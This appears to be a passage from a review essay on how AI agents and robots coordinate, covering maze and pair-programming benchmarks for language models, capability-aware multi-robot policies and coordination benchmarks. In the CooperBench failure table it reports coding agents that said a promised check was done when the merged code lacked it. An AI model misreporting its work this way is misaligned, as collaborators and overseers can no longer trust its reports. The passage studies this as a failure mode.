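where β sets the weight of the prediction. The second term rewards messages that reveal what the sender is going to do as well as what it sees. It comes from a lower bound on mutual information, which measures how much the messages M reduce uncertainty about the actions A:

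I(A; M) ≥ E[log q(a | m)] + H(A).

H(A) is the uncertainty about the actions before anyone reads the messages. Better predictions raise the bound. The extra network is used only during training.

Zhu and colleagues trained a separate model on each of five sets of tasks. Two sets come from AliceBob, a grid world in which an agent can collect a diamond only while a teammate stands on the button of the same colour. Two more contain StarCraft battles, and the last contains two football drills. The table shows average win rates. DT2GS and RIT also train one model per set, but without messages. The last column gives the better result from two methods that train a new model for every task, also without messages.

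| Set of tasks | MCS | DT2GS | RIT | Best single-task method without messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AliceBob, two agents | 98% | 4% | 100% | 62% |
| AliceBob, three agents | 99% | 52% | 83% | 56% |
| StarCraft, marines | 69% | 69% | 22% | 54% |
| StarCraft, stalkers and zealots | 92% | 55% | 43% | 36% |
| Football drills | 79% | 66% | 5% | 45% |

MCS is clearly ahead in the stalker and zealot battles and the football drills. The other results are weaker evidence for communication. RIT wins nearly every two-agent AliceBob game without messages, perhaps because each agent already knows where everything is. Five perfect training runs and one complete failure would produce RIT's 83% and wide spread between runs in the three-agent version. MCS ties with DT2GS in the marine battles, where Zhu and colleagues had set the threshold at 0.9, which lets through only the highest-scoring messages.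 Marines may also need little communication if they all shoot the weakest enemy in range.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the messages, because DT2GS and RIT differ from MCS in many other ways. The missing control is MCS with communication disabled. When Zhu and colleagues removed both the pruning and the prediction network, the win rate fell in every set, but those agents could still send messages. A very high threshold also tended to hurt performance, which is indirect evidence that the messages are useful.

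The comparison with single-task training has a similar gap, because no version of MCS was trained on a single task. Two older methods that communicate but train on one task at a time, TGCNet and MAIC, won almost nothing in AliceBob and averaged at most a 6% win rate in StarCraft. These scores suggest they hardly learned the tasks in the time allowed. On some tasks, a single-task method beat MCS. With five marines against six, HMASD won 60% of battles and MCS won 43%.

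The main limitation for transfer is that MCS was tested only on tasks it had trained on. Its agents also never had unfamiliar partners, because they all shared one encoder. Zhu and colleagues trained MCS from six random seeds, or four in football, so they could have mixed agents from different runs with little extra work. Based on the two-symbol radio example, I would expect such teams to do badly, because training on many tasks widens a code's vocabulary but still leaves the choice of symbols arbitrary.

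### Language models in a split maze

Agents can avoid arbitrary symbols by communicating in a language that others already know. Wittner describes a method by Li and colleagues that adds a training signal to make the agents' messages more like natural language. People can then read the messages, and the agents can interact with new partners, including humans, without further training. General-purpose language models already share natural language, so "There's a step ahead" means the same to models from two different companies.

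*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a pair of models can coordinate through a shared language. The two agents navigate a maze on a 6 by 6 grid. Each has a map with about half the cells hidden, but the two maps together show every cell. The agents can send up to 50 messages and must agree on every move. They can write in any format, but must use a set phrase to announce that they have arrived.

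Another model reads the conversation and extracts the agreed route. If the shortest route has *a* steps and the agents stop *b* steps from the goal, they score (*a* − *b*)/*a*. For example, a pair that stops two steps from the goal when the shortest route has eight steps scores 0.75. Agents may number the cells differently, so Davidson and colleagues check the route under many numbering systems and use the most favourable reading.

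Each model also tried to solve the maze alone, first with the complete map and then with both half-maps. The second version tests whether a model can combine the information without talking to anyone. About half of the 32 models had near-perfect scores with the complete map, and about a third did significantly worse with the two half-maps. Nearly every model did worse working with a copy of itself than working alone. The conversations were short, and few failures came from reaching the message limit.

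GPT-5 was the main exception, scoring 0.99 when paired with a copy of itself. Its few failures came from the grading, and its score dropped little even on 10 by 10 mazes. GPT-4.1 mini can solve the mazes alone, but with its copy it scored 0.39 and reached the goal in only 1% of runs. The drop from working alone to working in a pair was especially large for distilled models, which are small models trained on a larger model's outputs.

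Part of the gap comes from the set-up. A model working alone could review its answer, while a pair had to agree on each move as it went. The grading also failed when copies of Claude Sonnet 4 split up to explore separately, which the rules didn't clearly forbid. These problems are unlikely to explain a drop as large as GPT-4.1 mini's.

A conversation between two copies of Grok 3 shows how a shared language can fail. The first agent gave coordinates with the row first, without saying so, and the second put the column first. The start and the goal have the same coordinates in both systems, so neither agent noticed the difference. The cell to the right of the start was open, and the one below it was a wall. When the first agent suggested moving right, to (1, 2), the second objected that its map had a wall at (1, 2), by which it meant the cell below. The first agent accepted this, although its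 own map showed (1, 2) as open, and they agreed to move down into the wall.

The two-symbol problem can also arise between identical models communicating in plain English. They share the same training, but when that training contains two common conventions, they can still pick different ones.

### The first message

People avoid such mix-ups by making sure that both sides mean the same thing, which psychologists call grounding. OpenAI's o3 does this in its first message, which lists every cell of its map with coordinates, states that row 0 and column 0 are at the top left, and includes questions about particular hidden cells. GPT-4.1 mini describes only the cells next to the start and includes a question about what its partner sees there.

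Davidson and colleagues had language models label conversations from 53 pairings for signs of grounding, such as sharing maps and agreeing on the start and the goal. Pairings with more grounding scored higher, with a correlation of 0.69. Planning several moves ahead was also associated with higher scores, but only in pairings that had done some grounding. Stronger models do more of both. The analysis accounts for model strength, but it can't prove that grounding caused the higher scores.

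Who speaks first also matters. The table shows average scores for several pairings, along with each model's score when paired with its own copy.

| Stronger and weaker model | Two copies of the stronger | Stronger speaks first | Weaker speaks first | Two copies of the weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and GPT-4.1 mini | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| o3 and GPT-4.1 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
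| Grok 3 mini and GPT-4.1 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Grok 3 mini and GPT-4.1 mini | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

The order makes no difference for o3 and GPT-4.1, but in the other pairings the team does better when the stronger model goes first. This seems to be because the second model imitates the first. When GPT-4.1 mini begins by suggesting a single move, o3 partly adopts its style. o3 still proposes coordinates but no longer lays out its whole map, and the two plan one step at a time.

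This suggested a remedy, which Davidson and colleagues call relay inference. In the test, o3 spoke first and a weaker model soon took over its side of the conversation. A single opening message from o3 substantially raised the scores of GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The message provided a coordinate system and an example of how to use it. It couldn't have revealed the route, because o3 had seen only half the map. When two weak models started the conversation, bringing in o3 helped less the longer they had been talking.

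The remedy makes an unstated convention explicit. An instruction to put the row first might work as well in this maze, but someone would have to know in advance which conventions could clash and be able to instruct both agents. Davidson and colleagues argue that this is unrealistic when agents belong to different organisations and situations are hard to foresee.

### Two programmers in one repository

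GPT-5 did much worse in a test of joint programming than in the maze, where its score was nearly perfect, so the maze result does not establish that stronger models have solved the problem. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks built from 12 open-source software libraries. In each task, two agents must add different features to the same code. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines, and a reference solution shows that they are compatible, but they usually affect overlapping parts of the code.

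Each agent sees only its own assignment and works in its own copy of the code. The agents can message each other at any time, and a message appears in the partner's prompt at the partner's next step. At the end, the evaluation merges their changes, using a small model to resolve trivial conflicts, and runs the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if all the tests pass. For comparison, a single agent builds both features.

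Across five models, pairs of agents succeeded about 30% less often than single agents. The loss was larger for the strongest models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose agents succeeded in about 25% of tasks as pairs, roughly half their success rate alone. The gap was widest on tasks of medium difficulty. In a small experiment on 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four.

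In a later version of the study, Khatua and colleagues tested whether the pairs failed because the programming was too hard or because dividing such work is always a handicap. Even when each agent could build its own feature alone, pairs of the best models failed about half the time. Pairs of human developers under the same constraints solved about nine tasks in ten, compared with three in ten for the agents.

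### What to say, when to say it and whether to act on it

Both agents in these pairs ran on the same model and wrote in the same language, so mismatched communication codes can't explain most of the failures. When Khatua and colleagues blocked all messages, the success rate didn't change significantly. Yet when agents could send messages, they spent up to a fifth of their steps doing so, and for four of the five models the messages reduced conflicts between the two sets of changes.

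Khatua and colleagues attribute this to the agents talking about where to edit but not enough about what the code should do. Agreeing on line numbers prevents two agents from overwriting each other but doesn't make their code work together. One pair divided the lines perfectly and still failed, because the agents never discussed which parameter values to use.

Timing also matters. When an agent's first message contained a plan, 29% of runs ended in conflicting changes, compared with 52% otherwise. Runs without conflicts also had more plans per question and more references to specific lines and files. Frequent questions may be a sign that a pair is already having trouble. As in the maze, a specific opening message went with better results, although here it only helped the agents avoid conflicting changes.

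To find out why pairs failed, Khatua and colleagues read through 50 failed runs and assigned each a main cause:

| Cause | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong expectations | 42% | An agent hears exactly what its partner will add, then writes its own code as if the addition won't exist |
| Broken commitments | 32% | An agent promises a check at lines 100 to 104 and reports it as done, but the merged code doesn't contain it |
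| Poor communication | 26% | An agent asks which of two approaches its partner prefers and gets no answer |

With only 50 runs, the ranking of the causes is uncertain. The true share could be about 29 to 56% for wrong expectations and 16 to 40% for poor communication. The categories also depend on the researchers' judgement. Still, in about three quarters of the runs they reviewed, the main problem was that an agent didn't use what it had heard or didn't do what it had said, rather than the exchange of information.

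Knowing what to do with a message is therefore a separate ability from understanding it. In the maze, Grok 3 accepted its partner's objection without asking why their maps seemed to disagree. Grok 3 mini did better in a similar situation, when Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly described an open cell as a wall. Grok 3 mini pointed out that Gemini's own map showed the cell was open, and Gemini corrected itself. Grok 3 mini could catch the error because Gemini had already shared its map. The programmers in CooperBench couldn't see each other's code, so they had to take a partner's report on trust.

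Khatua and colleagues suspect that training makes this harder. Developers teach models to be wary of claims they can't verify, which is sensible when users may be trying to mislead them. In a team whose members work separately, the same caution could lead an agent to disregard a teammate's true report. A simpler possible explanation is that the agents lose track of earlier messages while they work.

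The successful pairs got round the problem by making precise promises. They confirmed who would do what, assigned exact ranges of lines, or offered their partner a choice between fully specified plans. Khatua and colleagues recommend pasting the relevant code into messages so that a partner can check it. Better prompts alone helped only a little. According to the later version of the study, the agents also had trouble using version control, the software programmers use to share and merge changes, so some of what looks like poor teamwork may be a lack of practice with the tools.

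The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are much better programmers. Better programming should raise the scores of both single agents and pairs, so a higher pair score wouldn't by itself show better coordination. For newer models, it would be more useful to measure how often a pair fails when each agent can build its own feature alone.

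## Agents with different capabilities

The two coding agents in each CooperBench pair ran on the same model, so either could have done the other's job. Robots are often less interchangeable, since one may carry more or see further than another, and a repair or a weak battery can change what any of them can do. A policy trained with one set of robots then has to work with another, and its success depends partly on how it tells the robots apart.

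### A number or a description

The simplest way for one network to control different robots is to number them. The network receives a robot's observation o and number i, and learns a different behaviour for each number. *Generalization of Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Policies via Awareness and Communication of Capabilities* (Howell, Rudolph et al., 2023) replaces the number with a capability vector cᵢ, which lists measurable properties such as payload, speed and sensing range, with a 0 for any property the robot lacks. The policy changes from π(a | o, i) to π(a | o, cᵢ).

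Suppose three robots supply a building site that needs 3 units of concrete and 3 of lumber. In each round, every robot makes one trip to one depot. Then a new robot replaces the third one:

| Robot | Concrete per trip | Lumber per trip | Job in the old team | Best job in the new team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Concrete | Lumber |
| Robot 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Concrete | Lumber |
| Original robot 3 | 0 | 1.0 | Lumber | |
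| Replacement | 1.0 | 0 | | Concrete |

The old team finishes in three rounds, and the new one can finish in five. But if the replacement inherits the number 3, a numbered policy sends it to the lumber depot, and it comes back empty every time. If robots 1 and 2 keep leaving the lumber to robot 3, the team never finishes. Calling the replacement number 4 doesn't help either, because the input for number 4 was always zero during training and its weights still have their random starting values. MARL-GPT had a similar problem with its untrained action for attacking a seventh enemy.

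A policy that receives robots' capabilities as input has more information about how to control an unfamiliar robot. If robots with capability vectors (0.8, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.1) did best by fetching concrete, the network can extend that pattern to a robot with (1.0, 0), even if it has never controlled one.

Robots 1 and 2 are harder to get right because both need a new job even though their own capacities haven't changed. If they know nothing about the replacement, all three robots fetch concrete for two rounds. Robots 1 and 2 turn to lumber only when the site has enough concrete, so the whole task takes seven rounds instead of five. To avoid this, they need to know their teammate's capabilities as well as their own.

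### Passing capabilities between robots

Howell and colleagues use a graph network for this. Each robot is a node, and each communication link is an edge. Robot i combines what it receives as

hᵢ = σ(Σⱼ φ(xⱼ)),

where xⱼ encodes robot j's observation and capabilities, φ is a small network that all the robots share, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. The sum covers robot i and every robot linked to it. A further network uses hᵢ and the robot's own encoding to choose an action. A sum can have any number of terms, so the policy works for any team size, and none of its weights belong to a particular robot.

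They trained policies on five teams of four robots, changing the team every ten episodes. One task was a simulated version of the building site, and the capacities in the table above come from its training robots. In the other, robots with circular sensing ranges had to cover as large an area as possible while staying connected. Two of the policies used the robots' numbers and three used their capabilities. Of those three, one had no communication between robots, one let robots share only their observations, and one let them share their capabilities too.

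On the training teams, policies given each robot's number generally earned about as much reward as policies given its capabilities. The policies given capabilities did better in both tasks on 100 new combinations of the same robots, in teams of three, four and five. On the building site, they kept this advantage in teams of up to 15. Howell and colleagues then tested teams of entirely new robots, leaving out the numbered policies because there was no sensible number to give a new robot. The other policies still worked.

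Sharing capabilities helped in only one of the tasks. On the building site, the policy without communication did best with new teams. Its robots could see how much of each material the site still needed, which lets them correct a poor division of labour, as robots 1 and 2 eventually do in the example. In the sensing task, the policy that shared capabilities did best. Two robots earn the most reward when the distance between them is just under the sum of their ranges, so each needs to know the other's range to position itself well. For example, a robot with a range of 0.3 metres should stand almost 0.8 metres from a teammate with a range of 0.5, but almost 0.6 metres from one with a range of 0.3.

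The new robots' sensing ranges, though, came from the same interval as those of the training robots, 0.2 to 0.6 metres, so the network only had to interpolate between values from training. The robots also differed in just one or two capabilities, and each could communicate with all the others.

### Generating a policy from capabilities

Fu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *CASH*, tested robots outside the training range. They also changed how the network uses capabilities. Adding a capability vector to the input leaves the same weights in charge of every robot, which can make the robots behave too much alike. Training a separate network for each robot allows more variety but leaves no network for a newcomer. CASH (capability-aware shared hypernetworks) is a compromise based on a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. It chooses an action in three steps:

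z = f(o), θ = h(o, cᵢ, c₋ᵢ), a = g(z; θ).

The encoder f summarises what the robot has observed. The hypernetwork h takes the current observation, the robot's capabilities cᵢ and its teammates' capabilities c₋ᵢ, and generates the weights θ. The last part of the policy, g, uses those weights to choose the action. All robots share f and h, but each gets its own θ, recalculated at every step. Two robots looking at the same fire can therefore act differently if one carries more water.

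Fu and colleagues compared CASH with a network that receives the robots' capabilities as part of its input. In one task, three robots put out two fires, and in the other, four robots mine two resources to meet a quota for each. QMIX and MAPPO are reinforcement learning methods, and DAgger is a form of imitation learning. The table shows success rates.

| Task and training method | Known teams, added input | Known teams, CASH | New teams, added input | New teams, CASH |
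|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighting, QMIX | 97% | 96% | 56% | 67% |
| Firefighting, MAPPO | 71% | 71% | 43% | 68% |
| Firefighting, DAgger | 17% | 100% | 8% | 92% |
| Mining, QMIX | 98% | 100% | 83% | 88% |
| Mining, MAPPO | 100% | 98% | 74% | 83% |
| Mining, DAgger | 35% | 88% | 30% | 83% |

The reinforcement learning rows are the better test of transfer because the two networks do about equally well on known teams. With imitation learning, the simpler network hadn't learned to handle even those teams. In the reinforcement learning rows, CASH loses less performance on new teams, but results varied widely between training runs, so the smaller gaps are uncertain.

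These tests used robots with capabilities well beyond the training range. Firefighting capacity was between 0.1 and 0.3 in training but reached 0.5 in the tests, and most of the new mining robots could carry twice as much in total as any training robot. However, the strongest firefighting robots were also the slowest in both training and testing. A robot that was both strong and fast would have been a harder test, since it might have needed a role that no training robot had.

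Because CASH generates new weights at every step, it should be able to respond when a robot breaks down. Fu and colleagues tested this in a simulated transport task by cutting one robot's speed by 75% halfway through. The average reward fell from 14.8 to 11.7 with CASH and from 12.9 to 9.8 with the simpler network. Both lost the same amount, so CASH's lead may just reflect better performance in general. In a pursuit task where a robot's sensing or capture range shrank, CASH again finished ahead but lost more, falling from 89 to 70 while the simpler network fell from 61 to 51.

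Capability information can also reduce performance. When policies trained on four robots controlled twelve in the transport task, CASH delivered 67% of the material, the network that received no capability information delivered 45%, and the network with capabilities added to its input delivered 32%. When Fu and colleagues trained on twelve-robot mining teams with MAPPO, the network without capability information succeeded with 90% of new teams and CASH with 71%.

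Neither CASH nor the graph network can accept a new kind of capability. A policy trained on speed and water capacity, for example, has no input for whether a robot carries a ladder.

### How much a replacement can cost

Mahajan, Samvelyan and colleagues (2022), in *Generalization in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, worked out how much a team's score can change when its members do. Each agent has d capabilities, scaled to add up to 1, and an influence weight aᵢ. The influence weights of the whole team also add up to 1. The main assumption is that the agents' contributions simply add together, so that the reward in state s is

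R(s) = Σᵢ aᵢ ⟨cᵢ, Ws⟩,

where W is a fixed matrix that determines how much each capability is worth in each state, and the angle brackets multiply matching entries and add up the results. The probabilities of the next state have the same form.

Now replace agent i with one that has the same influence and differs by at most ε in any capability. The best score the team can achieve changes by at most K aᵢ ε, where

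K = (s_max + γdV_mid) / (γ(1 − γ)).

Here s_max is the most that capabilities can affect the reward in one step, V_mid is half the old team's best score, and γ is the discount factor. The proof first bounds how much the replacement can change the reward and the transition probabilities in a single step, then adds up these effects over the rest of the task, which is why 1 − γ appears in the denominator. If the new team keeps the old team's policy, it falls short of its own best score by at most twice as much, 2K aᵢ ε.

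The loss therefore shrinks in proportion to the difference in capabilities and to the influence of the agent replaced. However, the formula gives only a weak guarantee. With two capabilities and γ = 0.99, 2K is more than 200 times the old team's best score. In a team of three equally influential robots, the formula could rule out a loss as large as that score only if the replacement were within 0.015 of the original on every capability. Mahajan and colleagues did find a close fit in a simple fruit-gathering game, where an agent's capabilities are the values it gets from each kind of fruit.

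The assumption also leaves out much of what makes coordination hard. If contributions add up, only the team's weighted average capability matters. One robot that carries only concrete and another that carries only lumber, each at 1 unit per trip, have the same average as two robots that each carry 0.5 units of either, so the formula treats the two pairs as identical. But on the building site, the specialists would finish in three rounds, while the generalists would need six.

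Mahajan and colleagues also considered rewards in which capabilities multiply each other, as when one robot's strength is useful only if another can see the way. A change of δ in one agent's capability can then alter the reward by up to an amount of order

αδ · s_max · k · 2ᵏ,

where α limits the size of the coefficients and k is the largest number of capabilities multiplied together. The factor k · 2ᵏ is 8 when k is 2 and 10,240 when k is 10. This is only an upper limit, so the actual change may be far smaller, but it does allow a small difference between robots to have a large effect. Mahajan and colleagues compare the problem to finding a needle in a haystack, because only the right combination of capabilities may score well.

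The problem is even more severe in their predator-prey game. Predators with strengths 1, 1, 1 and 2 can together catch prey of strength 5. If a predator of strength 1 replaces the strongest, the same attack fails and the whole team can lose points. Changing roles can't help, because the four predators are now too weak to catch that prey and have to choose another.

In the same game, Mahajan and colleagues tested whether standard networks could use capability information. The information helped when familiar predators appeared in new combinations. But no predator in training had been stronger than 3, and when the team included one of strength 4, agents that knew everyone's strength did slightly worse than those that didn't. In StarCraft, knowing each unit's health or accuracy helped in some battles, while knowing its type gave little advantage when types appeared in new combinations. This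 is probably because health is a quantity, whereas the unit type was just a label that, like a robot's number, contains nothing about what a healer, for example, can do.

### One model for many bodies

General-purpose robot models might need less information about what a new robot can do, because they have already learned from many kinds of robot. Most are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *HWAM* (2026) lists two that transfer skills between robot bodies, Physical Intelligence's π0.7 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1. But a model can control many kinds of robot, one at a time, without having to account for a teammate. In December 2025, *Transforming Monolithic Foundation Models into Embodied Multi-Agent Architectures for Human-Robot Collaboration* still described such models as "fundamentally single-agent systems".

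In 2026, several groups adapted foundation models for collaborative tasks. *CHORUS* (Doshi, Gao et al., 2026) fine-tuned π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, to control three kinds of wheeled robot with different arms. For each task, people steered the robots through 25 to 45 demonstrations. Each robot then ran its own copy of the model, using only its own camera images, its joint positions, and a prompt giving its type and role. The robots didn't exchange messages.

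In three two-robot tasks, such as lifting a laundry basket together, the model's average success rate was 64 percentage points higher than that of policies trained from scratch. Part of this gain came from better perception, because the other policies sometimes mistook nearby objects for the tape measure they needed. Another part looks more like coordination, because the robots trained from scratch often failed to synchronize, and one would drive off with its side of the basket before the other had a grip.

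A comparison with separately fine-tuned copies of π0.5 isolates the benefit of learning from both robots' points of view. One robot held out a book and moved it sideways, and the other had to follow and take it. The shared model succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts, while a copy fine-tuned only on the receiving robot's data succeeded in 9. Both started from the same pre-trained weights, so the difference comes from the demonstrations seen through the partner's cameras. A model trained for a harder three-robot task, carrying a basket through a door, succeeded 90% of the time.

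These tests used the same kinds of robot, in the same jobs, as the demonstrations. The prompt names the type of robot but, like a robot's number, doesn't give its payload or reach. A robot with an unfamiliar name would therefore pose the same problem as robot 4 on the building site, unless the model knew something about it from pre-training.

*World Dreamer v5-lite* (Wu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to plan the movements of all the robots. The model combines their camera views into a shared map of the workspace and produces a separate series of actions for each robot. Training sometimes removes all of one robot's camera views, but the model still has to predict that robot's actions. This teaches it to rely on the other robots' cameras, which would be useful if a replacement robot had poorer sensors. The model was trained on more than 10,000 hours of recordings, which included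 20 simulated types of robot. It succeeded in 78.8% of attempts across four real tasks, some of them with mixed teams of LeKiwi and OpenArm robots, and beat the best rival by 13.8 points.

The model was trained on data from both real robots and RoboFactory, the simulated benchmark on which it scored 74%, so neither score measures transfer to an unfamiliar team. Here too, each robot has a numbered slot with its own learned embedding. The model also receives the relative positions of the robots' cameras, which should carry over to a new robot more easily than the slot number.

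Two other projects suggest that pre-training on single robots doesn't provide enough coordination by itself. In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Vision-Language-Action Models via Reinforced Fine Tuning*, Xu, Wong and colleagues (2026) argue that this training lacks the fine coordination that joint work needs. They added it through further training with rewards, which raised average success rates by 16 to 44%, but their physical tests used two arms of the same make, Franka. In *Be My Eye* (2026), the robotics company Astribot trains each robot to compress its camera views into a short code for its partner. Errors in the partner's actions help to train the code, much as they do for the two robots at the doorway, so a partner trained separately would probably need to learn the code first.

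### The missing swap

None of these scores measures how a trained team performs when an unfamiliar robot joins it. The small networks of Howell and Fu and their colleagues have passed versions of such a test, but only in simple environments, with one or two capabilities that the designers chose and measured. The large models can handle real baskets and doors, but their published results cover only teams like those in their training data.

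*Physical AI* (2026), a monograph that Shanghai AI Laboratory published in October, reflects this gap. It has full chapters on foundation models for manipulation and for whole-body movement, but only one section on multi-agent collaboration, in the chapter on physical agents. "Collective physical AI" appears in the part on the future.

A direct test would fine-tune a model on several mixed teams, describe each robot's payload, reach and sensors in the prompt, and then replace one robot with a type that appeared in none of the demonstrations. Running the test again with a false description would show whether the model uses the information. If the model gives a robot the same job whether the prompt describes it as strong or weak, its choice doesn't depend on the description. The new robot would also need to be tested alone, since a team could fail because the model can't control the new arm.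 The main obstacle is a lack of data on robot teams. Doshi and colleagues point out that the large collections of robot recordings consist overwhelmingly of robots working alone.

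## How general-purpose language models coordinate on tasks new to them

There is plenty of text about people working in teams, but there are few recordings of robots doing so. A language model has probably been trained on recipes for two cooks, sports reports and many discussions about who should do which part of a job. It may therefore be able to work out what the objects in a new task are for, follow written rules and predict what a sensible teammate would do. But it may still fail to act at the right moment alongside partners with plans of their own. Researchers have tried to measure this ability to coordinate separately from how well a model does the parts of a task that one agent can do alone.

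### Four games and 198 questions

*LLM-Coordination* (Agashe, Fan and colleagues, 2023) tests language models in Overcooked, Hanabi and two chase games set in a maze of rooms. In Collab Capture, two agents try to trap an opponent, and one may have to open a door for the other instead of joining the chase. In Collab Escape, the agents have to repair two generators while an opponent hunts them. The team wins if either agent gets out, so an agent may do best to lure the opponent away from its partner.

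The models received the rules and a description of the situation as text, with no task-specific training or worked examples. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo did surprisingly well in Overcooked. The table compares its scores with those of two reinforcement learning methods trained in the game.

| Kitchen | Self-play | Population-based training | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 199 | 217 | 173 |
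| Coordination Ring | 191 | 174 | 140 |
| Forced Coordination | 152 | 170 | 180 |
| Counter Circuit | 122 | 140 | 160 |

In Forced Coordination, neither cook can finish a soup alone, so GPT-4 Turbo's lead there can't come from ignoring its partner. But the comparison favours the language model because it chose high-level actions, such as fetching an onion from a particular dispenser, and code turned each choice into steps. The trained agents had to choose every step.

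In Hanabi, which depends more on understanding what a partner knows and means, the trained agents were nearly perfect with their own partners, while the language models struggled. In Collab Escape, GPT-4 Turbo's success rate rose from 50 to 83% when it had to interpret its partner's behaviour before choosing an action. This is weak evidence, because each rate comes from six attempts (three from each of two starting positions), so the rise is from three escapes to five. Agashe and colleagues also found that the language models coped with unfamiliar partners, unlike agents trained by self-play.

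To see where the models went wrong, Agashe and colleagues picked 66 difficult situations from the four games and wrote three multiple-choice questions about each. The first tests whether the model understands the environment, the second whether it can tell what its partner intends or needs, and the third whether it can choose the best next action. In one situation, a cook is about to put the third onion in a pot and the other cook must decide what to do. The models were best at understanding the environment and worst at choosing the next action, where some did worse than random guessing.

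### Better at mathematics, little better at joint planning

*Single-Agent Scaling Fails Multi-Agent Intelligence* (Hu and colleagues, December 2025) uses the same 198 questions in a comparison of 41 Qwen and Llama models. The gap between solo skill and coordination at 8 billion parameters also appears in smaller models. From the first Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters to a third-generation model with 1.7 billion, the average score rose from 16 to 48% on solo tests but only from 24 to 31% on the coordination questions.

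The next table shows large models from five releases of the Qwen family. The mathematics column is MATH-500, one of the four solo tests.

| Model | Mathematics | Understanding the environment | Understanding the partner | Joint planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 72B | 35% | 53% | 42% | 21% |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 44% | 64% | 45% | 32% |
| Qwen2 72B | 71% | 65% | 52% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 84% | 71% | 50% | 35% |
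| Qwen3 235B | 92% | 68% | 49% | 33% |

Joint planning improved at first, then levelled off at about a third of questions answered correctly, while mathematics scores kept rising. Qwen's average over the three coordination question types rose from 39% for its first 72B model to 52% for Qwen2.5, while its solo average rose much more, from 42% to 71%. Hu and colleagues' description of "little to no upward trend" in coordination across models of about 72 billion parameters is therefore too strong for Qwen.

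The test is also small, with 66 questions of each type, so the drop in joint planning from 36% to 33% amounts to about two questions. Oddly, the Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters beat the one with 8 billion on all three question types, by 16 points each on the environment and partner questions. How the models handle the question format might explain this better than how well they coordinate.

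A bigger objection is that the test ends once the model answers, so the model never has to keep a promise, notice that its partner has misunderstood or recover when the plan goes wrong. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that interactive tests remain essential, but point out that these are slow and expensive because they need many steps and repeated runs. The results are good evidence that joint planning lagged behind solo skill in those two model families, but they don't show whether newer models have caught up.

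### A survival world with changing joint tasks

Tessera and colleagues test coordination with ALEM, a benchmark that puts three agents in a two-dimensional survival world with nine levels. The agents gather wood and stone, make tools, eat, drink, fight monsters and find their way down through the levels. ALEM extends Craftax, an earlier survival game for testing reinforcement learning. An episode ends after 10,000 steps, or earlier if all three agents die.

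At the start of each episode, ALEM randomly turns some of the trees, ores, creatures and building sites into joint tasks of different kinds:

- In a synchronous task, two or three agents have to act on the same target in the same step. If the task is "hard", it fails unless enough agents take part. If it is "soft", one agent can do it alone, with some risk of failure, but the team earns a bonus for doing it together.
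- In a handover, one agent starts the job and another has to finish it before a deadline.

Suppose a tree requires two agents. One has to notice this and tell the other. They then have to walk to different sides of the tree, face it and act in the same step. If one agent stands between its teammate and the tree, the teammate hits that agent instead. The next tree may need three agents or only one, so the team can't learn a single routine for trees.

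Each agent also has a role. The miner makes pickaxes, the warrior makes swords and hits harder, and the forager is best at collecting water and food. This is soft specialisation, because any agent may try another's job but is less likely to succeed. A single difficulty setting controls how much the agents depend on each other, without changing how many joint tasks there are:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
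|---|---|---|---|
| Longest deadline for a handover | 17 steps | 10 steps | 6 steps |
| Chance that an agent fails a soft task alone | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| Chance that an agent succeeds at another role's job | 70% | 40% | 10% |

On Hard, a warrior that tries to make a pickaxe fails nine times in ten on average. The miner can't give it one, because agents can share food, water and raw materials but not tools. The warrior may do better to ask the miner for the stone or iron it needs.

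ALEM keeps two scores. Ordinary achievements, such as making a stone pickaxe or entering a dungeon, are worth up to 217 points. Achievements that involve joint action are worth up to 159. Each counts once per episode, whichever agent unlocks it. With both scores as percentages of their maximum, the total is

Total = (217 · Base + 159 · Coordination) / 376.

The language models play through text. At every step, each agent receives its last eight turns and a description of its surroundings, including how many agents each visible joint task needs. It replies with one action and may add a message of up to 400 characters to its teammates and private notes of up to 1,000 characters.

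### What 6% means

Tessera and colleagues tested 13 language models, each in a team with two copies of itself. On average, the teams earned about 6% of the maximum at every difficulty. The table gives some of the scores on Hard, with several points of comparison.

| Team | Base | Coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8% | 4.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.3% | 8.8% |
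| Gemma 4 26B | 5.9% | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Average of the 13 language models | 5.6% | 6.9% |
| MARL agents, 100 million training steps | 12.2% | 5.6% |
| MARL agents, 1 billion training steps | 13.6% | 17.6% |
| Scripted policy that sees everything | 7.3% | 17.0% |
| Three people, one game | 24.4% | 18.9% |

A score of 6% is less poor than it looks, because no one has scored close to 100%. Tessera and colleagues wrote a scripted policy to find out how many of the points are within reach. It sees the whole map, controls all three agents and tests each move in a simulator before making it, yet it earned only 31% of the total points on Easy and 11% on Hard. One handwritten policy doesn't set an upper limit, but these results make Gemini's 17.5% for coordination look much better than it does on its own.

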